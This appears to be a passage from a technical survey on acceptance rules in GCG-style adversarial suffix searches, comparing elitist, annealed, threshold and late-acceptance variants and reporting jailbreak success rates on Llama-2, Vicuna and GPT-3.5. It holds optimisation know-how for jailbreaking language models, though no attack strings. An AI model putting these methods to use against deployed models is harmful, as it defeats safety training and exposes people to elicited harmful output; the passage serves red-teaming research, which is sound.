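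Later work found an advantage for comma selection on a less artificial landscape. In *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima*, Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) modified OneMax by giving a small random share of strings a bonus, which turns them into local optima. Each string always gets the same score. With equal bonuses, comma selection is faster for some parameter settings, but for most reasonable settings the speedup is at most a factor of order $n\log n$. The speedup is limited because the strings with a bonus form a raised copy of OneMax, which plus selection can still climb.

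Random bonuses remove that limit. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) proves that plus selection takes longer than any polynomial in $n$ when the bonuses follow an exponential or Gaussian distribution. A plus search stuck on one peak is more likely to find a slightly higher peak than to find a string with more ones. It then moves to that peak, which is harder to leave and usually further from the all-ones string. Comma selection still reaches the target score in $\Theta(n\log n)$ evaluations, because it leaves a peak of any height whenever a batch contains no copy. The proof needs a $\lambda$ in a suitable range and bonuses without a sharp upper limit. If $\lambda$ is too large, nearly every batch contains a copy and the comma search gets stuck as well.

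Adjusting $\lambda$ during the run does not reliably solve this problem. In *Hard Problems are Easier for Success-based Parameter Control*, Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt (2022) describe a comma algorithm that enlarges the batch after failures, shrinks it after successes, and resets it when $\lambda$ grows too large. This algorithm solves Cliff in $O(n\log n)$ evaluations. It tends to fall off the cliff just after a reset, while batches are small, and climbs once they have grown again. On planted optima, however, Lengler and Sturm (2024) found in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms Are Slow on Multimodal Landscapes* that the adjustment keeps the algorithm from escaping. It is therefore about as slow as an elitist algorithm, and a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$ does considerably better.

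### What carries over to prompt search

Applied directly, the threshold theorem would suggest that GCG is almost elitist. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 300 bits, and with $n = 300$ the threshold of $2.18\ln n$ is about 12. A batch of 512 candidates is about 40 times larger.

That conclusion would be wrong, because GCG's proposals lack the copies that protect the bit-string algorithm. With 12 offspring, standard mutation produces at least one copy of the parent 99.6% of the time. GCG always replaces a token, so it copies the current suffix only when it happens to draw the token already there. With five good swaps in the pool and no such redraws, its loss rises at about 60% of steps even with 512 candidates. How often the loss rises depends on the batch size $B$ and on $p$, the chance that a candidate is a good swap, which changes during the run. GCG behaves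 much like an elitist search while $p$ is well above $1/B$, but its loss rises at most steps once $p$ is well below $1/B$. A run with a fixed batch size therefore goes through both regimes, and no one chooses when it switches.

The theorems' other assumptions fit GCG no better. Their mutations don't depend on the score, whereas GCG uses gradients to select candidates. A bit-string mutation can also change many bits at once, while GCG changes one token. The negative results assume a unique optimum, or at most a polynomial number of optima, but an attacker needs only one suffix with a low enough loss, and there may be very many. The theorems also describe growth as $n$ becomes large, so they are of little use for predicting what happens in 500 steps on 20 positions.

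Runtime theorems count the evaluations until a search first reaches its goal, so a comma algorithm still counts as successful if it loses the optimum at the next step. This measure suits an attack that returns the best suffix it has seen, but not one that returns its last suffix.

Leaving a good suffix wastes evaluations if most routes lead back to it, as on Jump. Leaving is better than staying if the suffix is isolated and has an unusually low loss but doesn't lead to better ones, as with planted optima of random height. The theorems show that both cases are possible, but only experiments on real models can show which is more common in token-forcing losses.

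### Cycling back to earlier suffixes

GCG does not check whether a suffix has already been the current one, so a later swap can undo an earlier one, and the search can waste effort alternating between two suffixes. In the original 2024 version of *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues named this the self-loop issue.

If the search returns to an earlier suffix on the same objective, the loss also returns to its earlier value, so a cycle of this kind requires loss regression unless all its suffixes have exactly the same loss. A rule that accepts only strict improvements therefore cannot cycle.

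Suppose GCG is at a suffix that no eligible swap improves, and it moves to a worse one by replacing token $a$ with token $b$. Changing $b$ back to $a$ would lower the loss. If $a$ is in the new list for that position, the reverse swap is one of 5,120 eligible swaps, and a batch of 512 includes it about 9.5% of the time. GCG then selects it unless another candidate is at least as good. Random sampling therefore makes an immediate return fairly unlikely at any one step, but a search that spends hundreds of steps near a local optimum has many chances to make one.

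Deterministic proposals make the problem much worse. If the current suffix determines the batch, it also determines the next suffix, so a search that returns to an earlier suffix repeats the same loop until the run ends. The original Faster-GCG replaced GCG's random sampling with a fixed order, from the most promising candidate to the least. To prevent loops, it recorded every suffix whose exact loss it had evaluated and replaced any that came up again with new ones. Looking up a suffix takes negligible time compared with running the model.

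The record changes the proposal rule but not the acceptance rule, so the loss can still rise. After a regression, the search cannot step straight back to the better suffix, because that suffix is in the record, so it has to reach a lower loss through other suffixes. The record also excludes accidental copies of the current suffix, which would otherwise protect against regression. This resembles tabu search, a classical method that forces exploration by forbidding recently visited solutions or moves.

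The later version of *Faster-GCG* measures repetition in ordinary GCG. With 64 candidates per step, 32 tokens to choose from at each position and 100 steps, an average of 5.9% of candidates across five test cases had already been evaluated. More than half of this repetition could come from redrawing the current token, which leaves the suffix unchanged, rather than from returning to earlier suffixes. If each position's list of 32 tokens included the current one, such redraws would account for 1 in 32 candidates, or 3.1%.

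Li and colleagues also tested the same version, which samples with a strong preference for promising candidates instead of in a fixed order, without the record. On Llama-2-7B, the average lowest loss was 0.268 with the full method and 0.563 without the record, which is worse than plain GCG's 0.350. The record is clearly important when sampling repeatedly favours the same few candidates. They did not test plain GCG with the record, but its low rate of repetition suggests a smaller benefit.

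### A path that regresses and an output that does not

nanoGCG, the implementation from Gray Swan AI, uses no buffer by default, and its documentation states that the default configuration runs GCG as the original paper describes it. That is true of its path through the search but not of its return rule, because its main output is the suffix with the lowest loss.

PandaGuard's code, whose GCG options closely match nanoGCG's, uses both rules. With the buffer size set to zero, the program still stores one suffix, but replaces it with the batch winner at every step, regardless of loss. It also logs each winner and its loss, and when the run ends, it returns the logged suffix with the lowest loss. The log begins with the first batch, so the program can't return the starting suffix even if every later one is worse.

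Regression is visible in nanoGCG's list of losses from every step, but not in its best loss. In comparisons, a new attack that returns the best suffix it has seen has an advantage over the published pseudocode, even if it searches no better. It doesn't have that advantage over nanoGCG's default output.

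## Accepting only improvements

Returning the best-seen suffix, as nanoGCG does, keeps regression out of the output but leaves the search path unchanged. The elitist rule removes regression from the path too. It finds the best candidate in the batch, $c_t$, just as GCG does, and then compares it with the current suffix:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } \mathcal{L}(c_t) \le \mathcal{L}(s_{t-1}) \\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

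A strict version uses $<$ instead of $\le$, so it rejects ties. Neither version needs an extra run of the model if the program has stored the current suffix's loss.

Whether the search accepts ties matters when many suffixes have the same loss. Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good suffixes, each with its own gradient and therefore its own candidates. This may eventually lead to an improvement, but the search can also cycle among these suffixes without making progress. Exact ties between different suffixes are rare when the loss is computed in high precision, but more common in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart.

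### What the rule guarantees

On a fixed objective without noise, the current loss never rises, so the frequency of regression, the largest rise and the final gap are all zero. The current suffix always has the lowest loss seen so far, so the attack gets the same loss whether it returns the last suffix or the best one. The strict version makes only finitely many moves, because it cannot return to a suffix it has left and the number of suffixes is finite.

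Accepting only improvements does not guarantee that the search ends at a low loss. In the invented eight-step trace, an elitist search would have stayed at 1.40 at step 3 instead of rising to 1.60. But the original search found its next suffix, with a loss of 1.00, by changing the 1.60 suffix. That next suffix may not have been a single swap away from the 1.40 suffix, so the elitist search could have ended higher or lower than 0.60.

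The guarantee also covers only the loss that the rule compares. If the attack scores each batch on a different training request, the rule keeps the loss on that request from rising at that step, but the average loss over all requests can still rise.

### Convergence theorems

Rudolph's *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* gives a classic result in evolutionary computation on what keeping the best solution achieves. It studies an algorithm that evolves a population of bit strings but does not guarantee that the best one survives. Each round, the algorithm recombines the strings, flips each bit with a fixed probability, and selects strings for the next round with probability proportional to their scores. Because mutation can turn any population into any other in one round, every possible population has a positive probability in the long run, including those without the optimum.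 The chance that the population contains the optimum therefore settles below 1, and the algorithm finds and loses the optimum infinitely often.

Storing a copy of the best solution found so far is enough to make the algorithm converge, even if that copy never produces offspring. In prompt search, this would change the return rule. Rudolph notes that the theorems do not cover elitist selection, in which the best solution also generates new ones. Elitist selection changes the search itself, which may help in some cases and hurt in others.

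Rudolph's later survey, *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*, covers that case. It gives two sets of conditions, either of which guarantees that an algorithm eventually finds the optimum. In the first, a single mutation can turn any solution into any other. In the second, a chain of smaller mutations connects every pair of solutions, and every solution, however bad, has some chance of surviving selection. If the algorithm also always keeps its best solution (elitist selection), it converges. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* extends the convergence conditions for elitist selection beyond bit strings and Euclidean spaces.

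An elitist version of GCG meets neither set of conditions, because one swap cannot change two positions and the search never accepts a worse suffix. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that it would find the best suffix, even with unlimited time.

Accepting only improvements can prevent a search from ever reaching the optimum, as a simple trap function shows. Suppose a bit string's score falls as its number of ones rises, except that the string of all ones has the highest score. An elitist search that flips one bit at a time usually reaches the string of all zeros. It then rejects every move, so its expected time to reach the optimum is infinite. Flipping each of $n$ bits independently with probability $1/n$ makes the jump to all ones possible, but from all zeros it takes $n^n$ attempts on average, or about $10^{26}$ for 20 bits.

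Even without local optima, a search that accepts only improvements can be slow. The survey describes functions on which every string except the optimum has a better neighbour, but a search that flips one bit at a time must follow an exponentially long path to the optimum. Flipping several bits at once allows shortcuts. When each bit contributes to the score independently, one-bit elitist search needs only about $n \log n$ steps. Suffix tokens interact, so prompt search is harder than this, but nobody has established how much harder it is for typical losses.

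Even when a convergence guarantee holds, it has little practical value. Rudolph notes that one could list every solution in a finite space in finite time. Drawing complete suffixes at random and keeping the best also converges, but a standard GCG run makes about 256,000 evaluations, far too few to search about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. The survey adds that convergence does not by itself give an algorithm any advantage in finding the optimum, since an algorithm that stores its best solution needs to visit the optimum only once.

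### Stalling in gradient-guided search

When an elitist version of GCG rejects a batch, it keeps the current suffix. If the objective is fixed, the gradient and the lists of promising tokens at each position also stay the same, so the next batch comes from the same pool of $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ swaps, out of about 640,000 possible ones.

The loss-regression formula $(1-p)^B$ also gives the chance that a batch of $B = 512$ contains no improving swaps, where $p$ is the share of improving swaps in the pool.

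| Improving swaps in the pool | One batch misses them all | Ten batches miss them all | Average number of batches until one turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | under 0.01% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 10.5 |
| 0 | certain | certain | never |

When no candidate in a batch lowers the loss, ordinary GCG still moves to a new suffix, which has a higher loss (or an equal one, in a tie) but also a new gradient and a new pool of swaps. The elitist search keeps its current suffix and draws from the same pool again. This causes only a small delay if the pool contains ten improving swaps, but if it contains none, every later evaluation is wasted.

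Random draws also make a stall hard to recognize. After ten rejected batches, the search has tried only about 63% of the pool, and more than half of the tenth batch repeats earlier swaps. If only one swap in the pool is an improvement, the chance of having missed it falls to 5% only after about 30 rejected batches in a row.

The elitist GCG in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* avoids this problem because its pool is small enough to test completely. Its prompts are strings of bits, so each position has only one alternative value. At each step, the algorithm tests every flip with a favourable gradient and takes the best one if it improves the objective. If none does, it halts, since another round would produce the same candidates.

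A stalled pool can still change if something other than the suffix changes. For example, new training data changes the gradient. *Claudini* describes attacks that rank tokens by a running average of past gradients. In an elitist search, this average would keep moving towards the current gradient after a rejection, so the token lists could change for a while before settling.

### True local optima and exhausted pools

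An elitist GCG search can stall at a suffix that is not a local optimum. A suffix is a local optimum for single-token changes if none of the roughly 640,000 possible swaps improves it. The search draws from a pool of only 5,120 swaps, or one in 125, so it can rule out improvements only within that pool. Because the gradient ranks swaps imprecisely, some swaps outside the pool may be improvements.

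For the toy loss $(e-1)^2$, the gradient ranks token C above token B, so a one-token candidate list contains only C. An elitist search rejects C because it would raise the loss, and it never tests B, which would lower the loss to 0.

Ordinary GCG does no better here. It moves to C, where the gradient ranks the original token first, so it moves back and repeats the cycle forever. A list of two tokens would include B, and both searches would find it immediately. Changing the acceptance rule would not help in this example, because the proposal rule alone causes the failure.

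Cardoso and colleagues' measurements suggest that the candidate lists used in practice leave out many improving swaps. If improving swaps for a token-forcing loss were spread over the 1,024 top-ranked tokens as evenly as those measured on the feature-activation task, about three quarters of them would fall outside a list of the top 256.

Checking whether a stalled suffix is a local optimum takes about 1,250 batches of 512 evaluations, two and a half times as many as a 500-step run. Even a suffix that passes this check may be easy to improve by changing two tokens at once, and there are nearly 200 billion such changes.

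### Random search without gradients

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first released in 2024) describes the best-known attack that uses the strict rule. The attack changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix and keeps the change only if it raises the log-probability of the first target token. It computes no gradients and needs one evaluation per step and access only to the model's output probabilities.

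Because the proposals do not depend on a gradient, the search cannot exhaust a short list of favoured tokens, but it takes longer to find improvements when they are rare. If exactly one of 640,000 single swaps lowered the loss, a search that drew such swaps uniformly would need 640,000 evaluations on average to find it. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps per run and up to ten restarts, although one restart was enough in most cases. Restarts let an elitist search start again after it stalls.

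Their rule uses only the loss on the first target token, so it can accept a step that raises the full token-forcing loss. For example, the harmless target "The sky is" has a loss of 1.13 if its token probabilities are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. If a change raises the first probability to 0.5 but lowers the second to 0.6, the first token's loss falls from 0.92 to 0.69, so the search accepts the change even though the loss of the whole target rises to 1.31.

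The reported success rates are weak evidence about the acceptance rule, because the attack also relied on hand-written prompt templates and chosen starting points. On 50 test requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the template alone had an ASR of 0% on Llama-2-Chat-7B. Adding random search raised it to 50%, and it reached 100% only when Andriushchenko and colleagues started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone reached 100%.

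The gain from 50% to 100% on Llama 2 came with a different starting point but the same acceptance rule. This is expected of an elitist search, which cannot climb out of a bad region and so depends heavily on where it begins, but it isn't proof, since a good starting point could help a search under any rule. *Claudini* later tested the method without its template or special starting points, and the method did much worse than GCG at forcing random targets.

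### RAILS

In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), the pseudocode for RAILS, a newer gradient-free attack, replaces the current string with the lowest-loss member of each new batch without comparing the two. As printed, RAILS therefore uses the batch-minimum rule with random token swaps. It is easy to mistake for an elitist attack because a figure caption describes it as perturbing the "current best string". RAILS records every candidate it evaluates but reads this history only after the search has ended.

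RAILS can therefore help test how much the gradient matters. Without its new loss and history-based selection, it differs from GCG mainly in drawing its swaps at random. With 20-token suffixes and 250,000 evaluations each, random swaps did about as well as gradient-guided ones on Llama 2 7B, with an ASR of 42% (reported spread of 4 points) compared with 45% for GCG (spread of 5 points).

In *Claudini*, by contrast, RAILS finished with far higher losses than GCG on random targets under the same compute budget. One possible explanation is that the opening of a compliant answer is an easier target than ten random tokens. Improving swaps would then be common enough for random draws to find them, and the gradient would matter most on targets where such swaps are rare. Neither study tests this. An ASR can also hide a difference in loss, because a judge marks each answer only as a pass or a fail.

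The full version of RAILS reached an ASR of 80%, and most of the gain came after the search had finished. Nurlanov and colleagues picked 100 candidates from the history, ran them on the model, used a judge to filter out the failures, and kept up to 20 of the rest for the final test. With this selection but without the new loss, the ASR was 77%. The stripped-down version, which uses the same search procedure but also lacks the selection, reached 42%. Choosing which candidates to return and how many attempts to allow therefore added about 35 percentage points, with no change to the acceptance rule.

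The new loss accounts for much less, but it changes which steps count as regressions. It finds the first target token that the model would not output by itself and replaces the penalty for every later token with a large constant. A swap that makes an early token wrong therefore sharply raises this loss, even if it makes the rest of the target more likely and lowers the ordinary token-forcing loss. RAILS mixes the two losses, so traces of its combined loss and the token-forcing loss can show regressions at different steps.

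### AutoPrompt's update test

AutoPrompt's implementation includes an acceptance test that the description of the method omits. Shin and colleagues describe choosing candidates with one batch of training data, scoring them on a separate batch, and keeping the best for the next round. They do not mention comparing the best candidate with the current prompt, so the description reads as a batch-minimum rule.

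*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses AutoPrompt to find prompts that bring out how two words are related. Its implementation adds the missing test by ignoring any candidate that does not improve the current loss. This is the strict elitist rule, though the paper still calls the method AutoPrompt.

The two versions would behave differently late in a run. AutoPrompt edits one random position per round and evaluates every token on that position's list. If all of these tokens are worse than the current one, the version without the acceptance test makes the prompt worse, while the version with it keeps the prompt and probably tries another position in the next round. On fixed data, the search would need about 72 rounds on average to try every position of a 20-token prompt and confirm that the lists held no improvement. If the data changes every round, as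 in Shin and colleagues' version, the lists change too, so a stalled search may start improving again.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to add an elitist check to GCG without changing anything else, although an appendix could contain one. Existing comparisons involve methods that differ in several ways at once. *Claudini* adds another difference by modifying Best-of-N, an attack that originally drew random variations of a prompt independently. In the benchmark, Best-of-N is an elitist search that changes the best suffix so far and keeps the result only if the loss improves.

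One algorithm that Claude designed for *Claudini* comes closer to the missing experiment. For the first tenth of its compute budget, it generates every batch from the best-seen suffix, which has the same effect as the elitist rule. After that, it moves to the best candidate of each round and regularly perturbs the best-seen suffix at random. But improving swaps are plentiful early in a run, so the batch-minimum and elitist rules would usually make the same moves then. The algorithm also combines several swaps at once, so the effect of the elitist phase can't be isolated from its results.

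The missing experiment would take little compute. With the same seed and exact losses, GCG and its elitist version follow the same path until the first batch in which every candidate is worse than the current suffix. At that point they have the same best-seen loss. If the pool still contains ten improving swaps, the elitist version will probably find one within two more batches, while GCG first has to get back to the loss it had before the bad batch. If the pool contains none, the elitist version has reached its final loss, and only GCG can still improve on it.

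## Accepting worse candidates by chance

An annealed rule lies between GCG's rule, which always moves, and the elitist rule, which can stall. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a worse candidate with a probability that falls as the increase in loss gets larger.

### The Metropolis rule

The usual formula comes from physics. *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) traces it to a 1953 paper by Nicolas Metropolis and colleagues, who simulated interacting particles on an early computer at Los Alamos. Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's loss minus the current suffix's loss, and let $T$ be a positive number called the temperature. The search accepts the candidate with probability

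$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\Delta/T}\right)$$

The rule accepts a candidate whose loss is 0.05 higher 61% of the time at $T=0.1$, but only 0.7% of the time at $T=0.01$. If the loss is 0.2 higher, the figures are 14% and about two in a billion. As $T$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the elitist rule that accepts ties. At a very high temperature, it accepts almost every candidate.

The temperature is in the same units as the loss, so a reported temperature means little unless the paper also defines its loss. Suppose a target has 20 tokens and a swap raises the loss, summed over those tokens, by 1.0. At $T=0.1$, a search using the summed loss accepts this swap about once in 22,000 tries. If the search instead divides the loss by the number of target tokens, the rise is 0.05 and it accepts the swap 61% of the time at the same $T$.

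In the long run, a Metropolis search at a fixed temperature visits each suffix with a frequency proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(s)/T}$. This holds if the search can reach every suffix and its proposals are symmetric, meaning that from either of two suffixes it is equally likely to propose the other. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that asymmetric proposals need the Hastings correction, which multiplies the exponential in the acceptance rule by the probability of proposing the reverse move divided by that of proposing the forward move.

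GCG's proposals are asymmetric because each suffix has its own gradient and its own lists of promising tokens. Every swap on the lists is equally likely, so for a single random candidate the correction factor is 1 if the reverse swap is on the new suffix's lists and 0 if it isn't. A corrected search would therefore reject any swap it couldn't propose reversing, and would need an extra gradient pass at the candidate to check this. An attacker wants one good suffix, not a representative sample, and so can reasonably skip the correction, but theorems about reversible searches then no longer apply to the attack.

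### Cooling, and the condition for convergence

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced simulated annealing in 1983. Their method lowers the temperature during the run, by analogy with the slow cooling of a metal, so that the search explores widely at first and settles later. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes a typical cooling schedule by its initial and final temperatures, the number of steps at each temperature, and the factor that reduces the temperature. The textbook advises trying several schedules on each problem.

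Cooling helps most when a problem has structure at several scales. *Simulated Annealing Beats Metropolis in Combinatorial Optimization* (Wegener, 2005) constructs networks in which the search must find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all points. Some choices involve very heavy links and others light ones. A temperature high enough to sort out the heavy links scrambles the light ones, so no single temperature works. A falling temperature settles the heavy links first, then the light ones.

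Bruce Hajek gave the exact condition for convergence in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). Call the depth of a local optimum the smallest rise above its loss that a search must tolerate to reach a solution with a lower loss. Let $d^*$ be the greatest depth of any local optimum that is not a global one. If the temperatures $T_k$ fall steadily to zero, the probability that the current solution is a global optimum tends to 1 exactly when

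$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-d^*/T_k} = \infty$$

Hajek also assumed that the search can reach every solution, and that if it can get from one solution to another without exceeding some loss, it can also return without exceeding that loss. Each term in the sum is the chance of accepting a rise of $d^*$ at step $k$. If the sum is finite, the search accepts only finitely many such rises, even if it has infinitely many opportunities, and may stay stuck in the deepest trap.

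A logarithmic schedule, $T_k = c/\ln(k+1)$, meets the condition if and only if $c \ge d^*$. If the deepest trap in a prompt search is 0.5 deep and $c = 0.5$, the temperature is still 0.04 after 256,000 steps, the number of candidate evaluations in a standard GCG run. Reaching 0.01 takes about $5\times10^{21}$ steps. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) compares logarithmic cooling to an exhaustive search and calls it typically too slow for practical use.

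Practical schedules usually multiply the temperature by a constant factor instead, which makes the sum finite. If the temperature starts at 0.1 and falls by 1% per step, the sum for a depth of 0.5 is about 0.12. Even a search that proposed the necessary uphill move at every step, forever, would accept it only 0.12 times on average. By step 500 the temperature is below 0.001, and the search is effectively elitist.

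Nobody knows $d^*$ for a token-forcing loss, and it differs between models and requests. $d^*$ also matters at a fixed temperature. *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing* (2020) relates a single quantity to both the optimal cooling schedule and the spectral gap of the Metropolis search, which measures how quickly the search stops depending on its starting point. Even a schedule that satisfies Hajek's condition gives no guarantee about where a run of 500 steps will end.

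Cooling within a run can also be a poor choice. *RPEG* (2026), a system for training reasoning language models, finds efficient training plans with a Metropolis-style search that keeps the temperature constant during each run. Cooling by a constant factor instead reduced the throughput of its plans by 1% to 5%. Training plans are very different from adversarial suffixes, so this result shows only that cooling is not always better than a constant temperature.

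### Threshold accepting and late acceptance

Some rules accept worse candidates without drawing a random number. In *Threshold Accepting*, Dueck and Scheuer (1990) replaced the acceptance probability with a threshold $\theta$ that falls during the run. The search accepts any candidate with $\Delta \le \theta$ and rejects all others. This limits each rise in loss but not the total. With a threshold of 0.05, the search could accept ten consecutive rises of 0.04, raising the loss by 0.4. Comparing each candidate with the best-seen suffix instead would keep the total rise above the best loss within $\theta$.

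The search in *The Late Acceptance Hill-Climbing Heuristic* (Burke and Bykov, 2017) accepts a candidate if its loss is no higher than that of the current solution, or no higher than that of the solution that was current $h$ steps earlier. With $h=1$ this is the elitist rule. Larger values of $h$ allow more regression, especially while the loss is falling quickly and the old values are still high. The limit tightens automatically as the search improves. The rule depends only on which of two losses is lower, so dividing all losses by the target length does not affect which candidates are accepted, and there is no temperature to tune.

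The invented eight-step trace had three regressions. The table shows how each rule would treat the same candidate, given the same search history up to that point.

| Rule | Step 3: 1.40 to 1.60 | Step 6: 0.60 to 1.00 | Step 7: 1.00 to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-minimum | accept | accept | accept |
| Elitist | reject | reject | reject |
| Metropolis, $T=0.1$ | accept with 14% chance | accept with 2% chance | accept with 37% chance |
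| Threshold, $\theta=0.3$ | accept | reject | accept |
| Late acceptance, $h=3$ | accept | accept | reject |

Late acceptance accepts the largest of the three rises in loss and rejects the smallest. At step 6, it accepts the candidate because its loss of 1.00 is lower than the 1.60 from step 3. At step 7, it rejects the candidate because its loss of 1.10 is higher than the 1.00 from step 4.

### When annealing beats hill climbing

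In theory, whether accepting worse candidates helps depends mainly on the shape of the valley the search has to cross. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2018) compares an elitist algorithm with Metropolis-style searches on functions with valleys of adjustable length and depth. The elitist algorithm has to jump the whole valley in one mutation, so its running time grows steeply with the valley's length. A Metropolis-style search can cross in smaller steps by accepting worse candidates along the way, and its running time depends mainly on the depth.

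Suppose the current suffix has a loss of 0.60 and no single swap improves it. One swap leads to a suffix with a loss of 0.75, and a second swap leads from there to one with a loss of 0.40. Every other nearby suffix has a loss too high for the search to accept. A Metropolis search at $T=0.1$ that draws uniformly from all 640,000 single swaps needs about 6.4 million proposals on average to reach the suffix with a loss of 0.40. An elitist search that draws random two-token changes needs about 195 billion. The Metropolis search would be slower if the intermediate suffix's loss were more than about 1.2 higher than the current one's. Both searches need far more proposals than a normal attack's budget allows, so the quality of the proposals matters a lot under either rule.

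Annealing works well on problems with a series of shallow traps. In the test problem DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, the search has to set pairs of bits to 11 from left to right, but a pair at 00 scores slightly better than one with a single correct bit. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, proved that a Metropolis search solves this problem in time of order $n^2$, while the known bounds for several classic evolutionary algorithms were of order $n^3$.

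Doerr and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* that on most cliff functions a Metropolis search is slower than simple elitist algorithms, even at the best possible temperature. The search has to accept only one bad step before it can climb to the optimum, but the end of that climb requires a low temperature. Close to the optimum, nearly every bit flip is harmful, so the search can make progress only if it rejects almost all one-point losses. A temperature that low makes it extremely unlikely to accept the much larger drop at the cliff. Lowering the temperature during the search cannot help much either. The search reaches the cliff before the final climb, so it would need to start at a high temperature, which keeps it from reaching the edge reliably.

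Suffix search might meet many small obstacles, in which case a moderate temperature should help. It might instead meet one deep trap followed by a stretch where good swaps are rare, which would require a high temperature for the trap and a low one afterwards. A fair experiment would change only the acceptance test. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using language-model agents that improve solutions step by step. Its annealed search differs from its hill climber only in accepting worse results with some probability. The title favours the hill climber, but the agents' proposals are probably much better than random ones.

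### Annealing makes GCG greedier

In GCG, the most direct way to anneal is to find the best candidate in the batch, $c_t$, and apply the Metropolis test to that one:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{with probability } \min\left(1,\ e^{-(\mathcal{L}(c_t)-\mathcal{L}(s_{t-1}))/T}\right) \\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Annealed acceptance is equivalent to elitist GCG at zero temperature and to ordinary GCG at infinite temperature. Ordinary GCG always accepts the best candidate in the batch, even if its loss is higher than the current prompt's. Annealing therefore makes GCG accept fewer worse candidates, whereas textbooks introduce it as a way to make hill climbing accept more.

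Zhao and colleagues point out that GCG needs large batches because it always moves to a new candidate, and they call annealing "a more greedy change". Their version becomes stricter about accepting worse candidates during the run, which lets them use smaller batches.

Picking the best candidate in a batch before applying the acceptance test also changes the effect of a given temperature. Suppose the search is at a suffix where swaps raise the loss by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a batch is unlikely to contain any improvement. At $T=0.1$, the test accepts a single random candidate about 1% of the time. It accepts the best of 64 about 8% of the time and the best of 512 about 15%, because the best candidate in a larger batch tends to raise the loss less. Changing the batch size therefore also changes how often the search leaves a local optimum. *RPEG* also applies its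 acceptance test to the best of several proposals.

Zhao and colleagues compared plain and annealed GCG on 100 test items per setting and judged the results by phrase matching. Annealing with smaller batches cut the computation per step to 20–43% of plain GCG's. The figures below are for one suffix per item.

| Model and task | GCG, ASR | Annealed GCG, ASR | Speedup per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, harmful strings | 88% | 89% | 2.7× |
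| Vicuna-7B, harmful requests | 99% | 98% | 2.3× |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful strings | 57% | 55% | 3.9× |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests | 69% | 68% | 3.4× |

Differences of one or two points are far too small to detect with 100 items. For one suffix trained on several requests and tested on others, annealing lowered ASR from 98% to 94% on Vicuna and raised it from 84% to 88% on Llama 2, so the effect had no consistent direction. The attack evidently still worked with much less computation, but the comparison doesn't include plain GCG with the same small batches. Plain GCG might have done as well, in which case the acceptance test contributed nothing.

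The regression formula gives some reason to think the test helped. If one candidate in a thousand is no worse than the current suffix, cutting the batch from 512 to 128 raises plain GCG's regression rate from 60% to 88% of steps, and the test can block some of those moves. But annealing did not help in every combination. When Zhao and colleagues added it to their screening method with GPT-2, the ASR for individual requests on Llama 2 fell from 81% to 74%, though computation also fell by about a fifth.

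### The annealing option in the original code

The llm-attacks repository, released by Zou and colleagues, appears to contain an annealing test that the paper's pseudocode lacks. The test is optional and seems to be off in the standard configuration. Its temperature falls linearly from about 1 to almost 0 over the run.

Such a schedule would change little until the very end. Halfway through, at $T=0.5$, a batch winner whose loss is 0.05 higher than the current suffix's still has a 90% chance of acceptance. That chance falls to one half only at a temperature of 0.07, which a 500-step run reaches with about 36 steps left. The test would reject large rises in loss earlier, including 86% of rises of 1.0 at $T=0.5$.

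"GCG" in a results table can therefore mean either of two acceptance rules, depending on whether annealing was switched on, which papers seldom mention. Most comparisons probably use the version without annealing. Zhao and colleagues, for example, treat annealing as their own addition. The documented settings of nanoGCG, Gray Swan AI's package, include multi-token swaps, a buffer and Zhao and colleagues' screening method, but no acceptance temperature, so a baseline run with it moves at every step. A paper that reports fewer regressions for a new method than for GCG should still state which code was used and whether annealing was on.

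### T-GCG: sampling from the batch

T-GCG brings temperature into GCG in a different way. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call it an annealing-augmented variant, but it does not use the Metropolis rule. It computes the exact loss of each candidate in the batch, as GCG does, and then draws the next suffix at random. Candidate $b$ has probability

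$$P(b) = \frac{e^{-\Delta_b/T_2}}{\sum_{m=1}^{B} e^{-\Delta_m/T_2}}, \qquad \Delta_b = \mathcal{L}(b) - \min_m \mathcal{L}(m)$$

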